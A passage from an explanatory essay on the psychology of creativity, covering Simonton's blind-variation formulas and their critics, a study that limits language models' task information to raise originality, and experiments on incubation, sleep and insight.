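In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013), Simonton quotes Campbell's definition of "blind". The ideas must be independent of the conditions in which they occur, and a correct idea must be no more likely at one point in the series than at another. Neither requirement involves chance. For example, a solver who tries the 720 arrangements of G, H, I, K, N and T in alphabetical order, starting with GHIKNT, reaches KNIGHT on the 445th attempt. This search is blind, though nothing about it is random, because a string's place in alphabetical order has nothing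 to do with whether it is a word.

In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) admits that he caused some of the confusion by calling the theory Darwinian and treating blind variations as random, although Campbell did neither. The philosopher Alexander Bain published a similar theory in 1855, four years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Malthouse and colleagues found in 2022 that exposing people to randomness did not make them more creative, but Simonton could fairly reply that the theory never required randomness.

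He also writes that all random variations are blind, but this is true only if every candidate is equally likely. A trained language model's draws are random but weighted, so they are partly sighted.

### Simonton's formula

Campbell gave no definition of creativity and only a loose one of blindness. Simonton tries to supply both with three numbers, each between 0 and 1. They describe one person's situation when an idea arises, whatever anyone else thinks of it:

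- p is the probability that the person produces the idea at the outset. An idea that comes to mind at once has p = 1, and one that comes only after a period away from the problem has p = 0.
- u is the idea's utility, meaning how well it turns out to work.
- v is how much the person knew about that utility beforehand, from 0 for ignorance, through about 0.5 for an educated guess, to 1 for full knowledge.

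The idea's originality is 1 − p and its surprise is 1 − v. Its creativity c is the product of originality, utility and surprise:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

Its sightedness s, the degree to which the person produced it because they knew it would work, is

s = p × u × v.

A laboratory puzzle that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931 can illustrate the formulas. Two strings hang from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other, and the task is to tie them together using objects in the room. The extension cord and the pliers below are real solutions, but the third idea and all the values of p, u and v are invented.

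| Idea | p | u | v | Creativity | Sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen one string with an extension cord | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Tie pliers to one string and swing it like a pendulum | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.855 | 0.005 |
| Rub one string so that static electricity attracts the other | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The extension cord works perfectly but is almost everyone's first thought, so it scores 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The pendulum works equally well but is much more original and surprising, so it scores 0.95 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.855. The static electricity is as original and surprising as the pendulum but doesn't work, so it scores 0.95 × 0 × 0.9 = 0.

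Unlikely ideas are usually surprising, but p and v measure different things. An unlikely event is surprising only if it forces people to change what they believe. In Simonton's example, a random digit generator is exactly as likely to produce 5446322662 as 9999999999, but only the row of nines would make anyone suspect a fault in the program.

Because the numbers describe a person's state of mind, the same invention can be creative for one inventor and not for another. Simonton's 2013 paper cites the Pelton water wheel, which two people invented independently. One adapted it from an earlier device. The other came up with it after a lucky accident and was the only one to apply for a patent. According to Simonton, the wheels were equally original and useful, and differed only in surprise.

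Blindness comes in degrees. An idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 scores 0.25 for both creativity and sightedness. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four arrangements had to be right, so Simonton gives each a v of about 0.25. Watson's search would have been much more sighted if he had used Chargaff's rules, by which certain bases occur in equal amounts.

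Simonton has changed his measure of blindness over the years. In 2013 he defined the sightedness S of a set of k ideas as the average of their separate scores,

S = (1/k) × Σ pᵢuᵢvᵢ,

and blindness as 1 − S. This has an odd consequence. An idea that a person knows to be useless has u = 0, so its sightedness is zero and the formula counts it as completely blind, even though the person knows all about it. By 2022 he was measuring blindness by v alone, which avoids the problem and is closer to what Campbell meant.

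### Hits, misses and Picasso's sketches

If creators cannot tell in advance which ideas will work, we would expect them to produce many that they never use. Scientists have often said that most of their ideas fail. Simonton quotes the physicist Michael Faraday, who wrote that even the most successful investigators realise less than a tenth of their suggestions and hopes. The poet Elizabeth Bishop left more than a dozen heavily corrected drafts of "One Art", a poem of 19 lines.

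For many years Simonton applied the same reasoning to whole works. Simonton (2021) argues in *Scientific Creativity* that highly creative ideas must be rare because they need high originality, utility and surprise at once. A scientist who wants more of them must therefore accept more failures, and the people who produce the most should have the most successes. He had earlier made a stronger claim, the equal-odds rule, which holds that the proportion of successes does not depend on how much a person produces.

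The link between successes and total output is poor evidence that ideas arise blindly. Suppose one composer writes 200 pieces and another writes 50. If each piece has a 10% chance of success, they can expect 20 and 5 successes. If each has a 90% chance, they can expect 180 and 45. The more productive composer has more successes in both cases, so the link would appear even if composers nearly always knew what they were doing.

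The equal-odds rule is more specific, but several studies have challenged it, including Richard Hass and Robert Weisberg's 2009 study of the careers of two American songwriters. Simonton now says that the rule was never a proper test of Campbell's theory, because a finished work contains many ideas that have already survived selection and because other people judge its success. He is right, but the theory then loses one of its main statistical supports.

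Sketches are closer to the thought trials that Campbell had in mind. Picasso left 45 numbered and dated sketches for *Guernica*, his 1937 painting about the bombing of a Basque town. In a 2007 study, Simonton isolated 79 figures from the sketches and asked people to arrange them in the order that best showed progress towards the finished painting. Their orderings agreed closely (0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and by their judgement Picasso had not advanced steadily. He tried and then dropped ideas such as a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder. Simonton calls this backtracking and regards it as a sign of blind variation.

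Gabora (2011) offers several other explanations in *An Analysis of the ‘Blind Variation and Selective Retention’ Theory of Creativity*. An artist who moves from one part of a painting to another can seem to be going backwards. People also judge similarity by different features, and Picasso may not have shared the participants' view of what counted as progress. Even an abandoned sketch could have moved the work forward. For example, drawing the ladder may have shown him something about the whole composition that led to a later sketch resembling an earlier one.

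A simpler problem is that guided searches also backtrack. The Logic Theorist explored many dead ends, even though it chose each one for its connection with the goal. Picasso's backtracking shows that he did not know exactly what would work, but he could still have had a fairly good idea. Rodica Damian and Simonton argued in 2011 that *Guernica* owed something to his etching *Minotauromachy*, made two years before the painting.

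Simonton agrees that single cases cannot confirm the theory. He would like someone to collect a large, representative sample of well-documented creative episodes. He says the theory would be false as an account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people generally got their best ideas on the first try.

### Whether ideas are separate variants

The psychologist Liane Gabora also doubts that a creator's ideas form a set from which anything could be selected. In natural selection, many organisms live under much the same conditions, so we can say that some did better than others. Picasso made his sketches one after another, and Gabora argues that each one changed his view of what the painting needed, so he never judged two sketches by the same standard.

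Simonton replied that Picasso kept his old sketches and could compare them with new ones, so sketches made in sequence became simultaneous candidates. Gabora answers that an old sketch is not the same idea when the artist comes back to it. She imagines someone who gets stuck while designing a new kind of chair, goes home and throws beanbags to a baby. The next day the designer looks at the same drawing and thinks of a beanbag big enough to sit on.

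Her argument works well against treating creativity as natural selection, and Simonton no longer thinks the theory needs Darwin. It is less effective against the claim that creativity is search, because someone who tries on a coat and learns from it that they want a shorter one has still rejected the coat.

Gabora's own account, honing theory, is a stronger challenge to that claim. It holds that the creator starts with a vague idea and considers it in one context after another until the details become definite. The creator may then be clarifying a single idea without rejecting any candidates. Simonton responded that honing describes routine problems, or the polishing that follows a discovery, and Gabora says that this misrepresents her theory.

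Simonton's own definitions partly support her. He says that a procedure that uses the error in each attempt to improve the next does not produce independent blind variations. If much creative work proceeds this way, his theory does not cover that work. It is hard to tell from Picasso's sketches how much creative work does, because both sides can explain them.

### Guidance by knowledge

Other critics object to the word "blind". According to Simonton, the psychologist Robert Sternberg argued that creative variations are sighted, and the computer scientist Subrata Dasgupta rejected the idea that creativity is Darwinian. Gabora explains that guidance weakens the comparison with evolution. We credit natural selection with adaptation because mutations are close to random. If a thinker's knowledge determines which ideas arise, that knowledge explains much of the improvement, and selection explains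 less.

Maria Kronfeldner made the point more exact with a definition from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, under which a mutation is directed if it is more probable than the reverse mutation because it is fitter. She argued that ideas can be more or less directed but are blind only if they are not directed at all, so an idea guided even slightly by knowledge of what will work is not blind. Simonton replied that blindness can be partial, as it is in eyesight, and that her argument depends on an analogy with evolution that the theory doesn't need.

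He seems right that blindness can be a matter of degree. But a theory that allows every degree of blindness has very little content until someone measures how blind creative thinking usually is. If "blind" only means that the thinker was not completely certain, Sternberg could accept the theory without changing any of his views.

Simonton mainly replies that he never denied the importance of expertise. Experts rely on what they know until it runs out, and only then have to guess. He grants that their knowledge also keeps them from producing hopeless ideas, since no modern chemist would think of explaining a reaction by phlogiston. But he calls this kind of sightedness trivial, because the ideas it excludes would not have been creative anyway.

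In the 40-step proof of the previous section, knowing which moves to ignore narrowed an impossible search to a short one. If exactly one path works, then by the reasoning Simonton applies to Watson, each path has a v of 10⁻⁴⁰ before the narrowing and about 10⁻¹² after it. Both values are practically zero, so by his formula the hopeless search and the easy one are equally blind. Any single path is very unlikely to work in either case, but the solver succeeds in the second because of knowledge that v leaves out.

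### The charge of circularity

Simonton's definition of creativity contains the factor 1 − v, and he defines blindness as a low v. A highly creative idea must therefore be blind, however people's minds work.

A little algebra shows how strong the guarantee is. Suppose that an idea works perfectly, so that u = 1. Then s = pv and

c = (1 − p)(1 − v) = 1 − (p + v) + s.

For a given s, the sum p + v is smallest when p and v are equal, and each is then √s. So c cannot exceed (1 − √s)², and a lower u only lowers this limit. The limit follows from the definitions alone, not from observations of creative people. The extension cord has a sightedness of 0.81, whose square root is 0.9, so its creativity cannot exceed 0.1² = 0.01, which is exactly its score.

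Simonton considers the objection that his theory has become a "mere tautology", like the statement that all bachelors are unmarried. He answers that his result is more informative. If one plots creativity against sightedness for many ideas, the points form a rough triangle, because highly sighted ideas all have low creativity while blind ones range from the most creative to the least. A computer simulation with 10,000 invented combinations of p, u and v produced this shape.

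The triangle is interesting, but it also comes from the formulas. Its upper edge is the ceiling (1 − √s)², and the simulation fills the space below it with made-up numbers. A consequence of a definition can be surprising, as many theorems are, but it isn't evidence about how people think.

He also shows that the conflict between creativity and sightedness remains if he leaves v out of both definitions. Creativity is then (1 − p)u and sightedness is pu, so creativity is utility minus sightedness. This removes one suspicious term, but the conclusion still follows from the definitions alone. Simonton conceded in 2022 that the theory "now seems like a tautological proposition", though he maintains that it makes predictions that could turn out false.

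An idea that comes to mind at once has p = 1, so the formula defines its creativity as zero, however brilliant it is. By this definition, nobody could have a creative idea on the first try. The prediction about first tries becomes a real test only if someone else decides which people and ideas are creative, using a standard that does not include p or v.

The formula also gives a strange result for Poincaré's idea on the omnibus, which he felt certain was right. If that certainty counts as knowledge, with v = 0.9, the idea scores only 0.1 even if p = 0 and u = 1. Simonton could answer that feeling certain is not the same as knowing, since Poincaré was sometimes mistaken when he felt certain. But he was usually right, so v can hardly have been zero, and it seems wrong that a mathematician with a better instinct for the truth should count as less creative.

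Experiments could test one version of the theory. Researchers would ask people, before they tried each idea, how likely it was to work, and have judges who had not seen these estimates rate the ideas for creativity. If the ideas the judges rated highly were mostly ones their creators had doubted, that would be good evidence for Campbell's theory. Other definitions of creativity would suit this test better than Simonton's.

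### Telling language models less about the problem

In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to AI systems that propose scientific methods. They used five language models and 12 tasks from biology, spaceflight, machine learning and neuroscience. For each task, a model first read some information about the problem, searched the scientific literature, and proposed borrowing one mechanism from one paper. It then read the full task description and wrote a program based on that idea. The researchers ran and scored the program.

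The experiment varied how much information the model had about the task when it chose the idea. One biology task was to find genes whose activity forms a spatial pattern across a slice of tissue. A model given little information read only that samples lay on a two-dimensional lattice and that it should rank features by how strongly their variation was organised across the lattice, with no mention of genes or tissue.

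Xu and colleagues collected 112 proposals for each model, task and level of information, and scored them with a version of Simonton's formula. They estimated p from how many proposals expressed the same idea, and u from how much the program improved on a baseline. Another language model estimated v by judging how far existing knowledge suggested that the idea would work. The top 1% of proposals had an average creativity score of 0.462 when the models read the full description and 0.530 when they read less.

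Part of this increase comes from the definition. With limited information, average non-obviousness (1 − v in the formula) rose from 0.609 to 0.713, and originality rose from 0.926 to 0.955. Both gains are many times larger than their margins of error. The utility of the most useful 1% of proposals rose only from 0.524 to 0.571, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so that gain is much less certain.

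Results from a comparison method support the same point. When Xu and colleagues let the models look for whatever papers seemed most helpful, the top proposals scored only 0.117 for creativity, but the best utility score was 0.530, not far below the 0.571 reached with limited information. The two methods' ideas differed much more in surprise than in usefulness.

The researchers also trained a language model to select proposals before anyone ran them. It learned from 40,733 earlier proposals and their results. When it discarded half of a separate set of 5,783, it kept 79% of the most creative 5%, whereas discarding at random would keep about 50%. This is useful because running the programs takes a lot of computing. But the model had learned from proposals for the same 12 tasks, so the result doesn't show that it could recognise a good idea for an unfamiliar problem.

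Xu and colleagues added both methods to an existing AI system for scientific discovery and tested it on five of the tasks. Its final scores improved on all of them. Its best program for the gene task applied a technique for finding the path of least energy between two states of a physical system. That program scored 0.918, compared with 0.906 for the original system and 0.853 for the best established method.

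Despite its title, the paper does not test blind variation in Campbell's sense, let alone random generation. The models had learned a great deal of science in training, could search the literature without limit, and were instructed to find the mechanism "most promising to transplant". Even the shortest descriptions identified the kind of problem they had to solve.

The experiment tests anchoring, the tendency to stay close to one's starting point. A model given the phrase "spatially variable genes" may go straight to the usual methods for finding them, while one given a description of patterns on a lattice has to draw on its knowledge more widely and may use ideas from physics. The results suggest that a well-informed generator can be more original when it has less information about the particular task. To test whether it also does better with less knowledge overall, the researchers would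 have to add a condition in which the models worked from papers chosen at random.

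## Unconscious thought, incubation and sudden insight

Campbell's theory allows a thinker's blind trials to be either conscious or unconscious. Poincaré believed more specifically that his mind kept combining ideas while he was thinking about something else. If he was right, people should sometimes make progress on a problem they have stopped thinking about. Psychologists can test this by interrupting people while they work on a problem.

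The English social theorist Graham Wallas introduced the subject's main terms in *The Art of Thought* (1926), drawing partly on Poincaré. He divided creative work into four stages, which are preparation, when the thinker deliberately studies the problem; incubation, when they set it aside; illumination, when the idea occurs to them; and verification, when they check it. Wallas believed that unconscious work goes on during incubation, but his stages only describe an order of events, and someone could pass through all four without doing any thinking during the break.

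### Why a break might help

In the cheap necklace problem, a person has four pieces of chain, each made of three closed links, and has to join them into one loop. Opening a link costs two cents, closing it costs three, and the budget is 15 cents. Most people try to join the pieces end to end, which means opening and closing four links, for 20 cents. The solution is to open all three links of one piece and use them to connect the other three pieces.

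According to *Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving*, people who take a break after struggling with this problem are more likely to solve it later. In Silveira's 1971 dissertation, as reported in John Anderson's textbook *Cognitive Psychology and Its Implications*, 55% of people solved it without a break and 85% solved it with a four-hour break.

Poincaré would have explained this by unconscious work. If the mind keeps working on the problem, the solution may arrive during the break or very soon after it. A mentally demanding filler task should reduce the benefit, assuming unconscious work needs some of the same capacity. A break should also help people who have only just read the problem and have not yet tried a wrong approach.

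A rival explanation is that people forget their mistakes during the break. Someone who keeps joining the pieces end to end is stuck because that idea comes to mind first, and it fades with time. On this view, people don't work on the problem unconsciously during the break, but make a fresh start when they return. Breaks should then help most when something has misled people, and people should still have to work out the solution afterwards. If breaks help because people are tired, doing nothing should help more than doing sums.

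A break may instead help because people come across a hint, in which case the benefit should depend on what they encounter. When people were stuck on Maier's two-string puzzle, he brushed against one of the strings, as if by accident, and set it swinging. Many of them soon thought of the pendulum, but few mentioned the swinging string when he asked how they got the idea. The hint had influenced them without their awareness, but they didn't need an unconscious search to find it.

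Silveira asked her participants to think aloud. Anderson reports that they did not return from the break with a finished solution, and at first worked on the necklace problem much as they had before. This counts against the idea that they had solved it during the break, though unconscious work might have brought them closer to a solution.

People sometimes keep thinking about a problem during a break from it. *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance* (McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that linked mind wandering during breaks to later gains in a writing task. Mind wandering is undirected but conscious, so some of what looks like unconscious incubation may be ordinary thinking that people did when the experimenter expected them not to.

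### How much breaks help

Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined the experiments then available and found that taking a break from a problem helped overall. Ken Gilhooly's *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* reports that the analysis covered 117 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.29. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the average person who took a break did better than about 61% of those who did not.

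Sio and Ormerod found that a break helped more on divergent thinking tasks, which ask for many ideas, such as uses for a brick, than on puzzles with a single answer. Longer preparation increased the benefit, and a demanding task during the break reduced it. On verbal insight puzzles, an easy task worked better than rest, which is hard to explain as recovery from tiredness. The smaller benefit with demanding tasks is consistent with unconscious work, but these tasks also leave people less opportunity to daydream about the puzzle.

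A later meta-analysis, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), did not find that difference. It combined 195 results from 52 studies and found an effect of d = 0.393, which puts the average person who took a break ahead of about 65% of those who did not. The effect varied with whether people saw helpful, irrelevant or misleading cues, but it was about the same however demanding the filler task was. The benefit of a break is therefore fairly well established, but one of the better reasons for attributing it to unconscious work is in doubt. Simone Ritter and Ap Dijksterhuis, who are sympathetic to that explanation, conceded in *Creativity—the unconscious foundations of the incubation period* (2014) that the factors known to change the effect were not enough to establish its cause.

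Breaks that begin as soon as people have read the problem should be more informative about unconscious thought, because people have not yet made mistakes that a break could help them forget. Gilhooly reports that such breaks have improved performance on divergent tasks and on decisions, but much of this evidence comes from studies of decisions, which have not held up well.

### Choosing better after distraction

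In 2006, Dijksterhuis and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* in which they told people a dozen facts about each of four cars, such as whether it had good mileage. The best car had the largest share of good features. Some people then thought about the choice for several minutes while others worked on an unrelated puzzle. The distracted people chose the best car more often. Dijksterhuis inferred that unconscious thought can handle more information than conscious thought, and newspapers advised readers to sleep on big decisions.

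The two experiments that compared complex choices in this way had only 40 and 30 participants. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) repeated the test with 399 students, under the conditions that the theory's supporters had identified as most favourable. Each student made one choice after thinking and another after three minutes of a word-search puzzle. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% after distraction, a difference that chance could easily produce. For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%.

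They also collected 61 results from published experiments. Forty-five showed no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and four favoured deliberation. The average effect was 0.15 in favour of distraction, but the results that favoured it came from small studies, and journals may have been less willing to publish small studies with the opposite result. A standard correction for this possible bias reduced the average to 0.018, which is close to zero.

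They also compared the large replication with six experiments by supporters of the theory. In those experiments, distracted people chose the best option 62% of the time, about the same as in the replication, but people who deliberated chose it only 31% of the time, not much better than guessing among four cars. Distraction seems to have looked better in the early studies because the people who deliberated did unusually badly. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that most people make up their minds while still reading about the cars. When students could deliberate for as long as they wanted, they took 23 seconds on average.

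Even a successful replication would have provided little evidence about creativity. The experimenter supplies all four cars, so participants may evaluate options unconsciously but don't need to generate any.

### Sleeping on a problem

Sleep might give better evidence, since a sleeping person can hardly work on a problem deliberately. The best-known experiments use the number reduction task. People see a string of eight digits, each 1, 4 or 9. They compare the first two digits and write down the same digit if the two match, or the third possible digit if they differ. Then they compare that result with the next digit, and continue to the end of the string. For the string 11449494, the results are 1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 9, and the last is the answer.

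Nobody tells the participants that the last three results always repeat the previous three in reverse order. The answer therefore always matches the second result, and anyone who notices this can stop after two steps.

In 2004 Ullrich Wagner, Jan Born and colleagues gave people some practice at this task, then had them sleep or stay awake for eight hours. Of the 22 who slept, 13 later discovered the shortcut, compared with five of 22 who stayed awake at night and five of 22 who were awake during a normal day. People who slept without practising first did no better than the waking groups, so sleep must have affected what the others had learned and not just refreshed them. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013), a review co-written by two of the original researchers, put the base rate of discovery at about 20%.

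In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021) tested whether dozing would be enough. They gave 103 people the same task and excluded 16 who found the shortcut early. The rest reclined in a dark room for 20 minutes holding a bottle, which tended to fall and wake them as they drifted off. (Thomas Edison is supposed to have napped like this, holding metal spheres.) Those who entered the lightest stage of sleep, called N1, spent little more than a minute in it on average, yet 83% of them later found the shortcut.

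In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments in a perceptual insight task*, Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this finding with a different task. People watched clouds of moving dots and learned from feedback which of two buttons to press. At first only the direction of movement mattered, and it was often hard to see. After 350 trials the colour of the dots also began to indicate the right button, but participants were not told. Löwe and colleagues preregistered the prediction that N1 sleep would help and that N2, a deeper stage, would not, but they found that N2 helped and N1 did not.

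| Deepest state during the break | Found the number shortcut (Lacaux and colleagues) | Found the colour rule (Löwe and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 15 of 49 (31%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| N1 | 20 of 24 (83%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| N2 | 2 of 14 (14%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

The two studies used different tasks, and light and deep sleep may help with different things. But the groups were small, and neither team could assign people to a stage of sleep, so those who slept deeply may have differed from the others to begin with. This evidence is too weak to recommend either kind of nap.

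In Lacaux and colleagues' experiment, people found the shortcut 94 trials after the break on average, whichever group they were in, and showed no sign of knowing it before then. If people had worked out the rule in their sleep, it is odd that they needed another 94 trials to benefit from it. Löwe and colleagues suggest that sleep weakens connections in the brain, including those that support the old strategy. This would help in the same way as forgetting a mistake, and would not require the sleeper to try out any new rule.

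Results for other kinds of problem have been mostly disappointing. Monika Schönauer and colleagues found no benefit from sleep for solving classic puzzles or working out how magic tricks are done (*Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*). In *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations*, Bieth, Decat and colleagues (2026) gave people a riddle about a girl called Zoe who throws a stone that lands in the sky. The answer is that she is playing hopscotch, and French children call the last part of the diagram "sky". After a 90-minute break, four of the 20 people who had stayed awake solved it, compared with one of the 20 who had napped without reaching REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, and five of the 44 who had reached it. These differences are too small to draw conclusions from. But compared with people who had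 stayed awake, those who had reached REM sleep judged distantly related words from the riddle to be more closely connected than they had before the break. Their memories may have changed in a useful way without leading them to the answer.

*Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving* (Sanders, Osburn and Paller, 2019) provides the most convincing evidence that what happens during sleep can help people solve problems. In the evening, 57 people tried a series of puzzles, each paired with its own music. While they slept at home, a device detected deep sleep and quietly played the music for half of the puzzles they had failed to solve. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which half. The next morning, the participants solved 31.7% of the puzzles whose music had played and 20.5% of the others.

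Each person was compared with themselves, so differences between people in sleep quality or intelligence cannot explain the result. Yet here too the solutions did not come at once, but were spread fairly evenly over the four minutes allowed for each puzzle. People who remembered more about the cued puzzles also solved more of them, so the music may have worked by strengthening memory, which then gave people better material to think about when awake.

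Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, used similar sounds to influence dreams. Brookshire (2026), in *Sound cues may turn sleep into a problem-solving tool*, reports that about three-quarters of the 20 participants, all of them lucid dreamers, dreamed about the puzzles. They solved 42% of the puzzles they dreamed of and 17% of the rest. People may be more likely to dream about a puzzle they have nearly solved, so this comparison does not separate cause from effect, unlike the one in Sanders and colleagues' experiment.

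### The feeling of getting warmer

If a solution builds up gradually in awareness, people should feel themselves getting closer to it. Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe tested this in *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (1987). They gave people algebra problems and insight problems, whose answers tend to come suddenly, when the solver sees the question differently. In one well-known example, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake in 60 days, and the solver has to say when they covered half of it. (The answer is day 59.) Every 15 seconds, people rated how close they felt to a solution.

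The ratings climbed steadily on the algebra problems, but on the insight problems they tended to stay low until just before people found the answer. People could also predict fairly well which algebra problems they would solve, but not which insight problems.

Some psychologists take such findings as evidence that insight is a different kind of process from ordinary reasoning. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* (Macchi, Turco and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposing "business-as-usual" view, which explains insight by the same deliberate, step-by-step analysis that people use on other problems. The ratings are compatible with that view, because an ordinary conscious search would produce flat ratings followed by a sudden answer if its evaluator gave no partial credit. For example, someone who goes through the six strings ending in -ght in search of KNIGHT has no sense of getting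 warmer, because each string is either a word or not.

### The mutilated chessboard

The best example of the ordinary view is in Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon's *In Search of Insight* (1990). Removing two diagonally opposite corners from a 64-square chessboard leaves 62 squares. The problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining board exactly.

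Most people start by placing dominoes, in their heads or on paper, and always end up with squares they can't cover. These failures don't prove that the task is impossible, because so many arrangements are left to try. A complete chessboard has 12,988,816 coverings, and Kaplan and Simon reported that a program needed 758,148 domino placements to show by exhaustive search that the mutilated board has none. One of their participants, a graduate student in chemical engineering, worked on the problem for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook.

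The short proof covers every arrangement of the dominoes at once. Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so cutting them off leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so once 30 dominoes are down, the two squares left have the same colour. They cannot be next to each other, so the last domino will not fit.

Once a person thinks of counting colours, there is almost nothing left to search. Kaplan and Simon argued that the hard part is also a search, but among ways of representing the problem. The solver asks which features of the board might matter, such as its symmetry, the number of squares in each row or their colours, rather than where to put the next domino. The list of features could also be endless, so this search needs a heuristic too. A good one is to notice what stays the same in every failed attempt. People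 who looked at their leftover squares could see that these were always the same colour.

Kaplan and Simon tested the idea by varying how noticeable the crucial feature was. One group had a board of blank squares and another had a coloured board. A third had the words "black" and "pink" printed on alternate squares, and a fourth had "bread" and "butter". The bread and butter group solved the problem about twice as fast as the blank board group, and needed fewer hints. Colour is such a familiar part of a chessboard that people overlook it, whereas "bread" and "butter" are unexpected there, so solvers are more likely to ask why they alternate.

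Macchi and colleagues describe a smaller example. One box holds two white balls, another holds two black balls, and a third holds one of each colour. Someone has rearranged the labels so that every one is wrong, and the solver has to identify the contents by drawing as few balls as possible. The contents could be arranged in six ways, but only two are possible if every label is wrong, and drawing one ball from the box labelled "black and white" shows which is correct. In an earlier study only 15% of people solved this problem, but 60% did when the wording drew attention to the labels from the start.

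Both examples suggest that a change of representation can come from attending to the right feature, without any special faculty. Macchi and colleagues object that this ordinary view does not explain when the change occurs, since failure often leads to more of the same failure. The objection is fair, because the student with the notebook had plenty of failed attempts to learn from and still went on for 18 hours. Kaplan and Simon's heuristic explains how a person could find the right representation, but is worse at predicting who will find it or when.

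Finding a better representation can still count as search if the solver considers several and rejects some. If the word "bread" makes someone think of alternation, and they consider no other new idea, this is search only in the loose sense.

### Whether sudden answers are better

Insight often brings a feeling of certainty, like the one Poincaré had on the omnibus. In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (2016), Carola Salvi and colleagues examined whether people should trust that feeling. They gave people word puzzles and visual puzzles with short time limits, and asked after each answer whether it had come suddenly or step by step. On the word puzzles, 94% of the sudden answers were correct, compared with 78% of the others. On the visual puzzles, the figures were 78% and 42%.

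This does not mean that people would do better by waiting for inspiration. Someone working step by step can offer a partial answer when time is running out, and many of the wrong analytic answers came in the last few seconds. If a person waited for an insight that never came, they gave no answer, which did not count as an error. People also classified their answers after giving them, so an obviously correct answer may have seemed more like an insight in retrospect.

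Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed that people can transfer a feeling of insight from one idea to another that doesn't warrant it. In *The dark side of Eureka* (2020), they gave 300 people true and false factual claims, some with one word scrambled, as in "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". People who unscrambled the word rated the claim as more likely to be true, especially if they had a sudden feeling of insight as they solved it, although solving an anagram gives no information about whether a claim is true.

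The two findings are compatible. In most puzzles, an answer that suddenly makes everything fit is probably right, so the feeling of insight is a useful sign. But that feeling comes from the mind's own evaluator, which can make mistakes. Macchi and colleagues describe a study of word puzzles in which people's pupils widened about half a second before they reported an insight, whether or not their answer was correct.

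### Looking for the work itself

People cannot report unconscious work, so Macchi and colleagues tried to detect it by measuring pupil size, which increases with mental effort. They gave 40 students the three-box problem for four minutes, and none solved it. The students then did easy sums for eight minutes and tried the problem again, and 11 solved it. Another 42 students did only the sums.

During the sums, the pupils of students who had never seen the problem gradually shrank, as did those of students who would fail to solve it. The pupils of the 11 who would solve it stayed about the same size. The three groups did similar numbers of sums and made similar numbers of errors. Macchi and colleagues concluded that the solvers had been working on the boxes unconsciously.

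The experiment is ingenious, but the evidence is thin. The difference between the groups' trends was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048, with a usual limit of 0.05), and it depends on 11 people. Researchers also cannot tell from a wide pupil whether mental effort is conscious or unconscious. Students who secretly kept thinking about the boxes while adding single digits would have shown the same pattern and had a better chance of solving the problem.

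Researchers have so far learned more from brain scans about the moment of insight than about what precedes it. In *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity* (2025), Maxi Becker and colleagues scanned people as they identified objects in Mooney images, black-and-white pictures with so little detail that they look at first like random blotches. When people reported a strong insight, activity patterns in visual areas changed more, and the amygdala and hippocampus, which are involved in emotion and memory, were more active. People also remembered those solutions better five days later.

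So the feeling of insight seems to accompany a real change in how the brain represents the picture. Supporters of the special-process view would expect this, but so would Kaplan and Simon, who thought insight was a change of representation. Deciding between them would require a scan that shows how the brain arrived at the new representation, and in particular whether it formed and rejected others first.

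People who believe in unconscious work disagree about what kind of work it is. Some describe it as automatic association by chance, much like Poincaré's colliding atoms. Macchi and colleagues think it is analytic, meaning that the unconscious mind picks out the relation most relevant to the goal without trying everything in memory. The weakening of old connections that Löwe and colleagues propose is also unconscious, but it involves no candidates and hence no search. So we can't infer that a process is search from the fact that it is unconscious. Even if we could prove that Poincaré's mind was working on the Fuchsian functions during his excursion, we still wouldn't know whether it was trying out combinations or had only dropped a bad assumption.

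## Intuition as learned recognition

People recognise an old friend's face at once, without trying out names. Herbert Simon, who explained the Logic Theorist's proofs and the mutilated chessboard by search, thought an expert's intuition was much more like recognising a face than searching. If he was right, an answer can come to mind without any awareness of steps because memory supplied it, and no hidden search is needed to explain it.

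### Three things people call intuition

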